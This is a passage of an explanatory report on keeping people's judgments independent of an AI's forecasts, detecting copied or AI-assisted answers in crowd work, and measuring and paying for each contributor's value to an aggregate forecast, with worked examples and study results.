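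Copying the machine can make the crowd's average more accurate. If people read the same news and their errors correlate at 0.4, the average of their independent forecasts has an error variance of 0.97. If everyone moved halfway to the machine's forecast, the variance would fall to 0.49. But the organisation could get the same 0.49 by hiding the machine's forecast from people and then averaging it equally with the crowd's. Collecting independent forecasts lets the organisation choose the weight and change it later.

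Some forecasting platforms have rewarded copying directly. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, analyse a score that subtracts the average Brier score of the other forecasters from a person's own. They prove that someone who knows nothing about a question should still report the average forecast rather than skip it. Suppose three others forecast 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A copier who reports 0.4 beats their average score by 0.027 whether or not the event happens. One of the two, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, judged that a new user could reach its top 100 within months by copying the community's forecast on every question. Copied forecasts also make the aggregate slower to respond to news, because people who copy on many questions seldom update their forecasts.

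### Why it is hard to undo copying afterwards

An organisation that knew exactly how much weight each person had put on the machine's forecast could recover that person's own view. If the machine forecast 100 and someone who gave it a weight of 0.5 reported 104, their own view was 108. Correcting all twenty reports this way would bring the error variance of the average back down to 0.11.

The correction can do more harm than good if the organisation has the weight wrong. If it assumes a weight of 0.5 when people used 0.25, it will exaggerate their disagreements with the machine, and the error variance of the average will rise from 0.13 to 0.50. In practice, the weight varies from person to person and from question to question, since people copy more when they know less. If someone copied the machine completely, their report contains none of their own judgment to recover. A yes-or-no answer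 also doesn't show how far the person moved towards the machine's answer.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes improving a crowd's estimate by using differences in how strongly people resist influence. But the most direct way to measure resistance is to ask people for their answers before and after they see other people's, and an organisation that does this already has their independent judgments.

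### Hiding the aggregate

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions, such as how many murders took place in Switzerland in 2006. They worked in groups of 12, gave five estimates for each question, and earned money for getting close to the truth. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing. When people saw others' answers, their estimates became much less spread out and they grew more confident, but the group's error didn't fall significantly.

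The groups' error fell slightly, so this isn't evidence that influence made them less accurate. The harm was that close agreement made their answers look more reliable than they were. The average that people saw could also be a poor guide. A few huge guesses pushed the average first estimate of Switzerland's population density to 2,644, when the correct figure was 184.

Data from Estimize, a website where financial analysts, students and others forecast company earnings, provide better evidence of harm to accuracy. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) compared users who had opened a page showing other people's forecasts before making their own with users who hadn't. Those who had looked were more accurate individually. But when Da and Huang averaged each group's forecasts separately, the group that hadn't looked had the more accurate average for 59% of 2,127 earnings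 announcements. People who looked may have differed in other ways, for example by having less information of their own, so the researchers ran experiments with Estimize in 2015.

In November 2015, Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts from all users until they had made their own. Before the experiments, its average forecast beat the Wall Street analysts' average 57% of the time. In the year after the change, it did so 64% of the time for the same companies. Other changes over those years could have contributed, although the improvement doesn't seem to come from having more forecasts to average.

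Forecasters could still see the Wall Street average after the change, so the experiments don't show what would happen if a platform gave people nothing to start from. Some might make wild guesses or stop contributing. The equivalent for an organisation with a strong AI would be to show people an ordinary public forecast and hide the AI's.

### Revealing it only to some people

The main Estimize experiment hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen people. Da and Huang matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by someone who could see the others. The forecasts made with others visible were individually more accurate and about 11% less spread out, but the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the truth for 62 of 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, while a simple test that treats each announcement as a coin toss gives about 0.02.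 The evidence for hiding the forecasts is good, but weaker than their figure suggests.

A platform could use this design permanently, showing the aggregate to most people, who may find it useful or enjoy seeing it, and hiding it from a random group for each question. The blind group's average would be an independent estimate, and comparing the groups would show how much people copy. If 20 people answer with independent errors of variance 2.25, even a blind group of five would have an average with an error variance of 0.45.

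Another option is to show different people different advice. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021) that AI advice made individuals more accurate but left them with less knowledge that the AI lacked. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it. Personalising the advice worked well for both individuals and groups.

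### Taking a private answer first

With human-first review, the organisation can use people's private answers for the aggregate and their revised answers for whatever decisions they have to make.

Estimize tried this in a pilot with 13 companies. The average of the private forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and the same for one. However, most of the differences were tiny. Going by the errors that Da and Huang list, the private forecasts were better by a total of 3.2 cents a share on the ten companies, and the revised forecasts were better by the same total on the two. The pilot suggests that private forecasts are more accurate more often than revised ones, but not that they reduce the average error.

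For yes-or-no decisions, the organisation can compare the two independent answers and ask a second person to settle any disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 10 existing datasets, including ones on skin cancer diagnosis and fake video detection. Combining AI answers with the judgments of people who hadn't seen them was more accurate in every dataset than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of the gain came from extra work.

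The method did better because people who had already formed a view were reluctant to give it up. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they accepted its answer only 34% of the time, while a second person who hadn't seen either answer agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. But when the AI was wrong, they rejected its answer 80% of the time, compared with only 47% for the second person.

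An organisation that mainly wants people to catch the AI's errors should therefore be careful with this method. It improved accuracy overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but when the AI was wrong, it was almost 12 points less accurate than AI advice. Having a more skilled person settle disagreements helps, as in the earlier example of the hospital that sends them to a senior radiologist.

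### Sharing reasons without numbers

Hiding everything prevents people from learning useful facts that others may know. A platform could share the reasons behind a forecast and leave out the probability. The DeepMind experiment described in the previous section partly supports this, since people were most accurate when they saw the evidence the AI had found but not its conclusion. Adding explanations to AI answers is different, because people still see the answer. Berger and colleagues found that keeping judgments independent was more accurate than showing AI answers with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all from a task where people working alone were barely better than chance.

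Shared reasons can still spread errors. If everyone reads the same mistaken news report, their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction even if they never see one another's numbers. Forecasters competing for prizes also have little incentive to share what they know. One top-10 Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less because sharing was a competitive disadvantage. After few people took part in the first round of a tournament on AI progress, the organisers required everyone to publish at least three comments. Paying for useful comments would be better than a quota, which people can meet with comments that reveal nothing.

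Discussion and influence can also improve a crowd's estimates. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) describes a model in which whether influence helps depends on how diverse and accurate the group is initially. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and likewise found that the starting estimates mattered. Groups were more likely to improve after interacting if a few of their first estimates were far too high. Those estimates distort a plain average, and the people who make them can move closer to the rest of the group after seeing its answers.

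An organisation may be able to get much of this benefit without letting people influence each other, by taking the median of their independent estimates, which extreme guesses barely affect. Discussion helps more when people hold different evidence or when someone has misunderstood the question. Almaatouq and colleagues point to later work in which open discussion sometimes did better than exchanging numbers and sometimes worse. It therefore makes sense to collect private answers first, let people discuss them, and test whether the answers from before or after the discussion are more accurate.

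### Contributors who use AI without saying so

Hiding the organisation's AI doesn't stop people from consulting one of their own. This matters most when the work needs independent human judgments, such as which of two chatbot answers people prefer. If the organisation only wants accurate facts, AI use may be harmless or even helpful.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise research abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific, another site for recruiting research participants, used one for a similar task in July 2023. Both estimates are approximate because they relied partly on a program that classified text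 as human or AI-written. Summarising also tempts people to use AI because it is tedious for them and easy for a chatbot.

In a second experiment with 720 workers, the researchers asked some people not to use AI and showed them the text as an image so that they couldn't copy it. This reduced estimated AI use from 28% to 16%. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use admitted to it. The AI-written summaries kept more of the essential keywords than the human ones, so each looked better, but they were much more alike, as in the forecasting example.

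Newer measurements of AI use vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people and found AI-assisted answers in under 10% of cases on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) measured AI use more directly, by linking ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers to the work they submitted. It found that AI assistance was rare and that a small share of workers accounted for much of it, but that researchers routinely approved the AI-assisted submissions. People who used AI to cheat may have been less willing to donate their histories, and the histories don't show the use of other chatbots. Still, if a few people cause most of the problem, an organisation can do more by identifying them than by making the task harder for everyone.

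Detecting whether people used AI may be difficult. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed AI use. Most of the 44 recognized it by a typical AI writing style or unusually fast work, and about a third noticed that different workers gave very similar answers. A worker who uses AI carefully can avoid the first two signs, and an honest worker may write in a way that looks like AI.

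Xu and Malkin found that the measures they tried to prevent AI use reduced it but didn't necessarily improve the data. In the 2023 experiment, workers asked directly not to use AI left more essential keywords out of their own summaries. Blocking copy and paste also removes one of the best clues that someone used a chatbot. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which can reveal text that appears all at once, but this is intrusive and of little use when the answer is a single click.

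### Paying for agreement that AI answers don't explain

Peer prediction rewards people according to how their answers relate to other people's, so the organisation doesn't need to know the correct answers. The simplest version pays people whenever their answers agree, which rewards them for copying the same AI. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding workers only for agreement beyond what AI-generated answers explain.

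Suppose workers label comments as offensive or acceptable. The organisation first has an AI label the comments, but doesn't show workers its labels. To score a worker, the organisation picks a comment that a colleague also labelled, and gives the worker a point if their labels match. It then picks a different comment that the AI labelled the same way, and takes a point away if the worker's label for the first comment matches the colleague's label for the second. It repeats this for many pairs of comments and averages the results.

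Suppose the AI labels half of the comments offensive and is wrong on 20% of each kind. Careful workers are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Among the comments that the AI calls acceptable, two careful workers give the same comment the same label 82% of the time. Their labels for two different comments match 62% of the time, because both workers call most of these comments acceptable. Their expected score is the difference, 0.20. Two people who copy the AI call all of these comments acceptable, so they always match in both comparisons and score zero.

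The table compares this rule with two simpler ones. One rewards agreement alone, and the other subtracts matches on different comments but ignores the AI's labels.

| Pair of workers | Plain agreement | Minus matches on any other comment | Minus matches where the AI's label is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| One careful, one copying the AI | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Both copying the AI | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

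Both simpler rules pay most when everyone copies. Only the last rule makes careful work the most profitable choice.

That result depends on the organisation's AI giving answers much like the ones workers copy. Suppose two workers copy the same different AI, which is also right 80% of the time but whose errors are unrelated to the errors of the organisation's AI. They would score 0.44, more than twice as much as careful workers. Real models share many errors, so the problem would usually be smaller. To rule it out, Zhang and colleagues assume that, once the organisation has accounted for its own AI's answers, careful workers' answers are more closely related to each other than copied answers are to careful ones or to other copied ones.

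They tested this with five language models on comments that people had rated for toxicity and on people's preferences between chatbot answers. The assumption held when the organisation and the cheaters used the same model, although some of the relationship between copied answers remained. It was less reliable when they used different models. The models included GPT-4 and smaller systems, all far weaker than those of late 2026, so an organisation would have to repeat the test with the chatbots its workers are likely to use.

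The method also assumes that, on each task, workers either report their own judgment or ignore it, so it doesn't reliably deter someone who blends their judgment with the AI's. The basic version treats questions as similar and workers as interchangeable, which could penalise an expert who often disagrees with less skilled colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the scores could identify cheaters by replacing some real workers with simulated cheaters. On the preference data, a randomly chosen real worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best alternatives. On the toxicity data, the method was only one or two points better than the same method without the AI's answers. Some real workers scored below the average cheater, so a low score is a reason to check someone's work but doesn't prove that they copied.

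Paying by this score also becomes harder as AI improves. If the AI in the example were wrong on 1% of comments instead of 20%, careful workers would score only 0.013, because nearly all their agreement would be on answers the AI had right. The organisation could multiply the payment per point by 16 to restore the incentive. Copiers would still earn nothing on average, but luck would have a much larger effect on everyone's pay.

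### Signs of copying in the data

Copying can be detected in several ways. When the twenty forecasters moved halfway to the machine's forecast, the standard deviation of their reports fell from 1.5 to 0.75, and the correlation between each person's errors and the machine's, r, rose from 0 to 0.55. If some people copy the machine exactly, their answers will also cluster on the displayed value.

AI systems on the benchmark ForecastBench show such clustering. On questions from prediction markets, forecasters could see the market price from ten days before the forecasts were due. Dominus describes a model whose forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. One of the top 30 entries was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions.

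Copying could also produce a respectable score. Submitting the displayed price every time would have scored about 70.9, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. About three quarters of leaderboard entries did no better. The benchmark's baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill came from the price, and copying it exactly would have scored higher.

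Dominus warns that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove the system copied it. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecast would be close to the price. People who look at the same evidence as a machine can also make the same mistakes, and their forecasts may converge because important news has come out.

An experiment can separate these explanations. ForecastBench ran its baseline models on the same questions with and without the price, and an organisation can do something similar with people. It could also run its AI twice and show one result to a random half of the group and the other result to the rest. Suppose the two runs give probabilities of 0.60 and 0.70, and the two halves report averages of 0.64 and 0.69. The displayed answers differ by 0.10 and the reports by 0.05, so people put a weight of about 0.5 on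 what they saw. An estimate from one question would be very noisy, but the organisation can average over many questions.

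## Measuring each person's contribution to the aggregate

An organisation that has collected independent judgments can work out how much each person's input improved the aggregate. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024) develop two methods in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*. One measures how the aggregate changes when a single contributor is removed from the full group, and the other averages the effect of adding that contributor to every possible smaller group. The research is about computer models that forecast disease, but the same formulas work for people.

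### Leaving one person out

The leave-one-out measure compares the aggregate's score with and without person i:

contribution of i = score of everyone − score of everyone except i

Higher scores have to mean better forecasts here, so squared errors need a minus sign. A positive contribution then means the person made the aggregate more accurate.

Suppose three people forecast a number and their errors are −2, −2 and +3. Their average has an error of −0.33 and a squared error of 0.11. Removing the third person would raise the squared error to 4, while removing either of the others would raise it to 0.25. The third person therefore contributes 3.89 and the others 0.14 each, so the least accurate forecaster contributes 28 times as much as either of the others.

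Now add a fourth person whose error is also +3. The squared error of the average rises to 0.25, and removing either of the two people who forecast too high would bring it back to 0.11, so each now has a contribution of −0.14. But if the organisation dropped both because their contributions were negative, the squared error would jump to 4. Their shared view is valuable, but the average is most accurate when it includes only one of them. An organisation that uses this measure to decide whom to drop should therefore remove one person at a time and recalculate everyone else's contribution after each removal.

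### Averaging over every possible group

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the gains from cooperation among the players. It imagines the contributors joining in a random order, and averages how much a person improves the aggregate at the moment they join. The person who joins first has no aggregate to improve, and Kim and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to score the absence of a forecast. They therefore leave out the orders in which the person comes first. With n people, the contribution of person i is the sum, over every group S of one or more others, of

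s!(n − s − 1)! / [(n − 1)(n − 1)!] × [score of S with i − score of S]

where s is the number of people in S. The first part is a weight that makes every group size count equally. In practice, this means averaging the person's effect on all groups of one, then on all groups of two, and so on, and then averaging those results.

For one of the two people with an error of +3, the average improvement is 2.5 when they join one other person, 0.28 when they join two, and −0.14 when they join all three. The average of these is 0.88.

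| | Leave-one-out, three people | Shapley, three people | Leave-one-out, four people | Shapley, four people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person with error −2 | 0.14 | 2.26 | 1.53 | 3.29 |
| Each person with error +3 | 3.89 | 3.82 | −0.14 | 0.88 |

The Shapley value still gives the two copies some credit, because each would help in a group that lacked the other. But together they get 1.76, less than half of what one person got for the same forecast alone.

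Ordinary Shapley values add up to the group's total gain, which makes them convenient for dividing a budget. They lose this property when the empty group is left out. Kim and colleagues suggest restoring it by using a naive forecast in place of the empty group, but this can change the ranking. If the naive forecast in the three-person example has an error of 4, the more accurate forecasters get 5.50 each and the third gets 4.88. The order reverses because each person now also gets credit for how well they would have done alone.

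An organisation that already has an AI could use the AI's forecast as the starting point. Suppose the AI and one person both have an error of −2, and a second person has an error of +3. The AI alone has a squared error of 4. Averaging each person's reduction in squared error over the two orders in which they could join the AI gives 0.07 to the person who agrees with it and 3.82 to the other. These add up to 3.89, the total improvement over the AI alone. This version suits an organisation that would never use its people without the AI, since it ignores how they would perform without it.

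### Where a contribution comes from

With a plain average and squared errors, the leave-one-out measure splits into three parts. Let e be the person's error on a question and a the average error of the other n − 1 people. Rearranging the formula that Kim and colleagues derive gives

contribution = [(2n − 1)a² − 2(n − 1)ae − e²] / n²

The first term depends only on the others, and over many questions it is largest when their errors are alike, because similar errors don't cancel. The middle term is positive when the person and the rest of the group err in opposite directions, and negative when they err in the same direction. The last term is a penalty for the person's own inaccuracy. For the third person in the example, the others' shared error adds 2.22, erring in the opposite direction adds 2.67, and the person's own error subtracts 1.

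Under the formula, a person improves the average whenever their error lies between a and −(2n − 1)a, so even a quite inaccurate forecast can be useful. If the average forecast of the other nine people in a group of ten is 2 too low, the tenth person improves it with any forecast between 2 too low and 38 too high. But this applies only to a single question. Someone whose errors were that large on every question would do more harm than good unless those errors were usually in the opposite direction from the group's.

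Kim and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations of forecasts that give a range of possible outcomes. They also find that an underconfident forecaster can offset the overconfidence of others. When two forecasters gave ranges that were much too narrow, a third whose range was almost twice as wide as it should have been brought the combined range close to the correct width, and was more valuable to the group than either of the other two.

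### What the COVID-19 forecasts showed

During the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined forecasts from more than 90 research groups. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the results as its official short-term forecasts. Kim and colleagues measured how much individual models contributed to combined forecasts of deaths. They scored each model with the weighted interval score, a proper scoring rule for forecasts that give a range of outcomes. Lower scores are better.

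In late November 2021, nine models forecast deaths in Massachusetts for the week ending 25 December. CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had the worst score of the nine, at 123.4, while Karlen-pypm scored 20.4. But CovidAnalytics-DELPHI was also the most important contributor, because it was the only model whose forecast was too high, so adding it moved the average up towards the actual number.

That was an unusual week. Across 2021 in Massachusetts, more accurate models generally contributed more. The same was true in a larger comparison of ten models, which covered all 50 states over 109 weeks. The table shows seven of the ten models.

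| Model | Weighted interval score | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 0.71 | 2.81 |
| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 0.92 | 3.11 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 42.8 | 0.17 | 1.87 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 45.8 | −0.21 | 1.06 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 51.7 | 0.21 | 1.23 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 52.1 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| PSI-DRAFT | 71.7 | −1.00 | −1.94 |

Karlen-pypm contributed more than BPagano-RtDriven, which was slightly more accurate, and USC-SI_kJalpha contributed more than MOBS-GLEAM_COVID despite a clearly worse score. Ranking these models by accuracy would get the broad order of their contributions right but misplace some in the middle. Five of the ten models had negative leave-one-out contributions, but only two had negative Shapley values. As with the two copies, the average wouldn't necessarily improve if the Hub dropped all five.

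The models made similar errors, which helps explain why each one added so little. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, analysed a selection of the Hub's models for COVID-19 cases and found that their errors had an average correlation of about 0.60. When they sorted the models into four clusters, the average correlation within clusters was 0.91. The Hub's combined forecast was only about 1% more accurate than its best single model. If 28 equally accurate models have errors that correlate at 0.60, their average has 61% of the error variance of a single model, and removing any one of them raises this by only 0.05 percentage points. Dudley and Eisenberg want forecasting hubs to publish both each model's accuracy and how much it improves the combined forecast, so that modellers have a reason to try new data and methods.

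### Weighting people by their past contributions

A decade before the COVID-19 study, *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) used the leave-one-out measure to find the most useful people in a crowd. Its contribution-weighted model averages each person's contributions on past questions, ignores everyone whose average is zero or negative, and weights the rest in proportion to their averages.

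They tested it on a website where 1,233 volunteers had forecast 104 events in politics, business and other fields. They kept the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions. About 220 of them had positive contributions. For yes-or-no events, their score is 100 × (1 − Brier score), so someone who always answers 50% scores 75. They predicted each event using weights calculated from all the other events.

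| Method of combining forecasts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.26 |
| Positive contributors, weighted equally | 86.46 |
| All 420 people, weighted equally | 83.73 |
| Top 220 people by past accuracy, weighted by accuracy | 80.07 |
| All 420 people, weighted by past accuracy | 77.35 |

The contribution-weighted model closed 28% of the gap between the plain average and a perfect score. Most of the gain came from choosing whom to include, and the rest from the weights. Budescu and Chen argue that individual accuracy is a poor guide because forecasters tend to be right or wrong together, so their scores depend heavily on the questions. A person's contribution depends on how well they do when they disagree with the crowd. People on this site also chose their own questions, so some may have scored well by picking easy ones.

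Predicting each event from all the others uses some information from the future. Budescu and Chen therefore also tested the model on 90 new events, updating the weights as each one was resolved. The model beat the plain average on 71 of them. They report a 39% improvement, but the average scores, 87.90 for the model and 83.56 for the plain average, imply 26% by the measure they used for the first test. On the 16 economic events, the model did worse than the plain average, scoring 78.59 against 83.73.

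Professional forecasters gave the model less information to use. In the European Central Bank's survey, the model raised the average score for inflation forecasts from 57.86 to 60.97. For economic growth, the model scored 54.48 and the plain average 53.39, both below the 57.15 that someone would score by giving every outcome the same probability. Weighting can't supply knowledge that the forecasters don't have. The inflation data also contain a real version of the three-person example, since 15 of the 76 forecasters with at least ten forecasts scored below 57.15 on average and still improved the group's forecast. Their contributions rose and fell over the years, which suggests that they relied on signals that were informative only at certain times.

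Later tests were larger. In *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model*, Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) used data from a multi-year forecasting tournament. They found that the model still worked well when they removed forecasters at random, gave it less information about past performance, or added simulated forecasters who tried to mislead it. *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, by Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues, gives results for eight groups of forecasters. The model closed 48–64% of the gap between the plain average and a perfect score in 2012–13, but only 10–38% in 2013–14. The smallest gains were in teams whose plain average was already above 95.

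Weighting by contribution beat weighting by accuracy in all eight groups. But weighting by accuracy beat the plain average in seven of them, so its poor results on the volunteer website may not be typical. None of these crowds included a strong AI, which might have left people much less to add.

### Why subtracting the machine's score doesn't work

If everyone answers the same questions, measuring contribution by subtracting the AI's score from each person's score leaves the ranking unchanged, because everyone's score changes by the same amount.

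Suppose an AI gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for two events, and only the first one happens. Its average Brier score is 0.13. One person copies the AI and also scores 0.13. Another gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and scores 0.185. Subtracting the AI's score leaves the copier at 0 and the other person at 0.055, which is worse. But averaging the copier's forecasts with the AI's changes nothing, while averaging in the other person's instead improves the score from 0.13 to 0.106.

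*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* shows the same problem in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Subtracting the market price's score, which researchers might do to find out which AI systems have information the market lacks, left the ranking by Brier score unchanged in every round. In July 2024 the price scored better than all 130 AI entries, so the ranking mostly reflected how closely each entry had tracked the price. Fourteen of the top 15 entries had been given the price, including the winner, a version of GPT-4o. Vaticinus estimates that the winner added no information to the price.

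When people answer different questions, subtracting the AI's score from each person's can change their ranking. It gives some credit to people who chose questions that were also hard for the AI, which makes the comparison of accuracy fairer. But it doesn't measure contribution, because it ignores whether a person's errors differ from the AI's. To measure contribution, the organisation has to combine the person's forecasts with the AI's and score the result.

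### How many questions it takes

Contributions are much harder to measure than accuracy. In the earlier example of twenty people with independent errors, each with a variance of 2.25, leave-one-out contributions average only 0.006. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, one person's contribution varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.05. It would take around 300 questions to show that a typical person's contribution was above zero. Ranking people would take more, because the differences between their contributions are even smaller.

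Shapley values in this example average 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so about eight questions would be enough to show that a typical person's value was positive. But that is a much weaker finding, because almost anyone improves a group of one or two.

Real records can be even less reliable. Vaticinus ranked AI entries on ForecastBench by how much they improved on the market price, then compared the rankings between random halves of the questions. Their reliability was 0.09, compared with 0.22 for the rankings by regression coefficient described earlier. These entries added very little to the price, which left little to rank, and people with more varied knowledge might be easier to tell apart. Even so, an organisation with few questions should measure the contribution of teams or types of contributor instead of individuals.

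### Missing answers

Most contributors skip some questions, and the organisation has to decide how to count the gaps. It can leave them out, or fill them in with the average or worst contribution on that question. In the COVID-19 table, Kim and colleagues used the worst score for each missing forecast. When they left the gaps out instead, Karlen-pypm, which had missed 6% of its forecasts, went from second to first on accuracy, and MOBS-GLEAM_COVID's leave-one-out contribution rose from −0.21 to 0.10.

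Filling in a skipped question with the worst contribution anyone made on it can reward a person for skipping. Kim, Shandross and colleagues (2026), in *modelimportance*, describe free software for these calculations and demonstrate it on three models' flu forecasts for four questions. They deleted one forecast from each of two models and filled each gap with the worst contribution on that question. One model's average fell from 37 to −18 because the errors on its missing question were very large. The other's rose from −75 to −61 because even the worst contribution on its missing question was small.

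Leaving skipped questions out of a person's average is fairer to people who skip at random, but it lets others raise their average by avoiding questions they expect to do badly on. It also gives too much weight to questions that few people answer. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, a typical leave-one-out contribution is about 120 times larger with five forecasters than with fifty. The organisation should adjust each contribution for the number of forecasters before averaging across questions. Otherwise, a few questions with few forecasters will determine the ranking.

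### Computing time and the rule for combining answers

The leave-one-out measure takes little computation because it needs only one extra aggregate per person. The Shapley value needs an aggregate for every possible group, or 1,023 for ten people and more than a million for twenty. With more than 12 models, the software took over 20 minutes to process five questions. Larger organisations can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which people could join the group. If they use plain averages and squared errors, they can also calculate the values exactly without listing the groups, because they depend only on the person's own error and the mean and variance of the others' errors.

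Users should check the software's settings, because it calculates leave-one-out contributions by default. The version that uses all groups gives each group the same weight, so its result isn't the Shapley value. With ten people, about half of the groups a person could join have four or five members, so medium-sized groups dominate the result. Shapley weights, which count every group size equally, are a separate option.

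The software can also combine forecasts by median instead of mean, which can change who seems useful. In the three-person example, the median error is −2. Removing the person with an error of +3, who contributed by far the most to the mean, leaves the median error at −2, so that person now contributes nothing. Removing either of the others changes it to 0.5, so each of them has a contribution of −3.75.

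The weights also affect a person's measured contribution. The person in the first section whose errors were typically twice as large as the machine's has a contribution of −4 in a plain average and 3.2 with a weight of 0.2. An organisation should therefore measure contributions with the rule it uses to make decisions. If it learns its weights from past data, it should relearn them each time it leaves someone out, because otherwise it compares its real aggregate with one it would never use. If most people's contributions are negative, it should try a better rule before concluding that they have nothing to add.

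## Paying by contribution

An organisation could calculate everyone's contribution with the leave-one-out or Shapley formulas and pay people in proportion. The market scoring rule, which Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed for prediction markets, builds the measurement into the payment instead. The organisation posts a forecast, which can be the machine's, and anyone may replace it with their own. Once the outcome is known, each person receives

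b × (score of their forecast − score of the forecast they replaced)

where b is the amount of money per point.

Suppose the machine gives an event a probability of 0.9 and a person rightly believes it is 0.8. Under the logarithmic score, changing the forecast to 0.8 loses 0.118 points if the event happens (ln 0.8 − ln 0.9) and gains 0.693 if it doesn't (ln 0.2 − ln 0.1). The person's expected gain is 0.8 × (−0.118) + 0.2 × 0.693, or 0.044. Someone who repeats the machine's 0.9 earns zero whatever happens. Someone who agrees with the machine but reports 0.8 to look original expects to lose 0.037.

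If a second person then moves the forecast from 0.8 to 0.85, the organisation scores their forecast against the 0.8. If the event happens, the first person loses 0.118 and the second gains 0.061. Together they lose 0.057, the same as one person would lose by moving the forecast straight from 0.9 to 0.85. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that the total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts. A hundred contributors therefore cost no more than one who reaches the same final forecast. The organisation's loss is also capped, at 2.30 points when the machine starts at 0.9.

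Luck has a large effect on these payments. On a question like the one above, the gain has a standard deviation of 0.324, more than seven times its average. It would take about 213 independent questions like this for the expected gain to reach twice its standard error. At $1,000 a point, the person earns an average of $44 a question but loses $118 on four questions out of five. After 20 questions, they have a 21% chance of having lost money overall, even though they were right about every probability. The organisation has to collect these losses, for example by giving people an opening balance and deducting from it.

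### The reward for effort stays the same

The market scoring rule gives people no more reason to do research than an ordinary proper scoring rule does. It subtracts the score of an earlier forecast, which the person can't change. This lowers their pay by the same amount whether they do research or copy, so the difference in pay between the two stays the same. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) describes a trader in such a market as essentially facing a logarithmic scoring rule at every moment.

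What changes is the cost to the organisation. Suppose the machine's probabilities are well calibrated, and that $50 worth of research would reveal the outcome for certain. Using 1 minus the Brier score, someone who copies a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.91 on average and someone who does the research scores 1. The organisation must pay $556 a point for the extra 0.09 to cover the cost of the research. The table gives the average pay per question:

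| Machine's forecast | Pay per point | Ordinary score, copying | Ordinary score, research | Change in score, copying | Change in score, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $556 | $506 | $556 | $0 | $50 |
| 0.99 | $5,051 | $5,001 | $5,051 | $0 | $50 |
| 0.999 | $50,050 | $50,000 | $50,050 | $0 | $50 |

Like a bonus for correcting the machine's errors, paying for the change in score avoids incentive collapse but pays very unevenly across questions. When the machine's forecast is 0.999, the researcher earns five cents on almost every question and nearly $50,000 on one question in a thousand.

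Most research leaves some doubt, so the organisation has to pay a higher rate for it. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* shows that, under the logarithmic score, the expected profit from research is the subsidy parameter b times the information the research provides about the outcome. Suppose the machine's forecast is 0.9, and a day's research would lead a person to lower it to 0.8 a third of the time and raise it to 0.95 otherwise. The research would improve the person's score by 0.026 points on average, so if the day costs $50, the organisation has to offer about $1,930 a point.

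The rule also conflicts with keeping judgments independent, because people need to see the machine's forecast to know whether they can improve it. If the organisation hides that forecast and still subtracts its score, people who are less accurate than the machine will expect to lose money, even when averaging their forecasts with the machine's would improve the result. The organisation would do better to collect a private forecast first, pay a small amount for it under an ordinary proper scoring rule, then reveal the machine's forecast and pay for any improvement on it.

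### Reporting early or holding back

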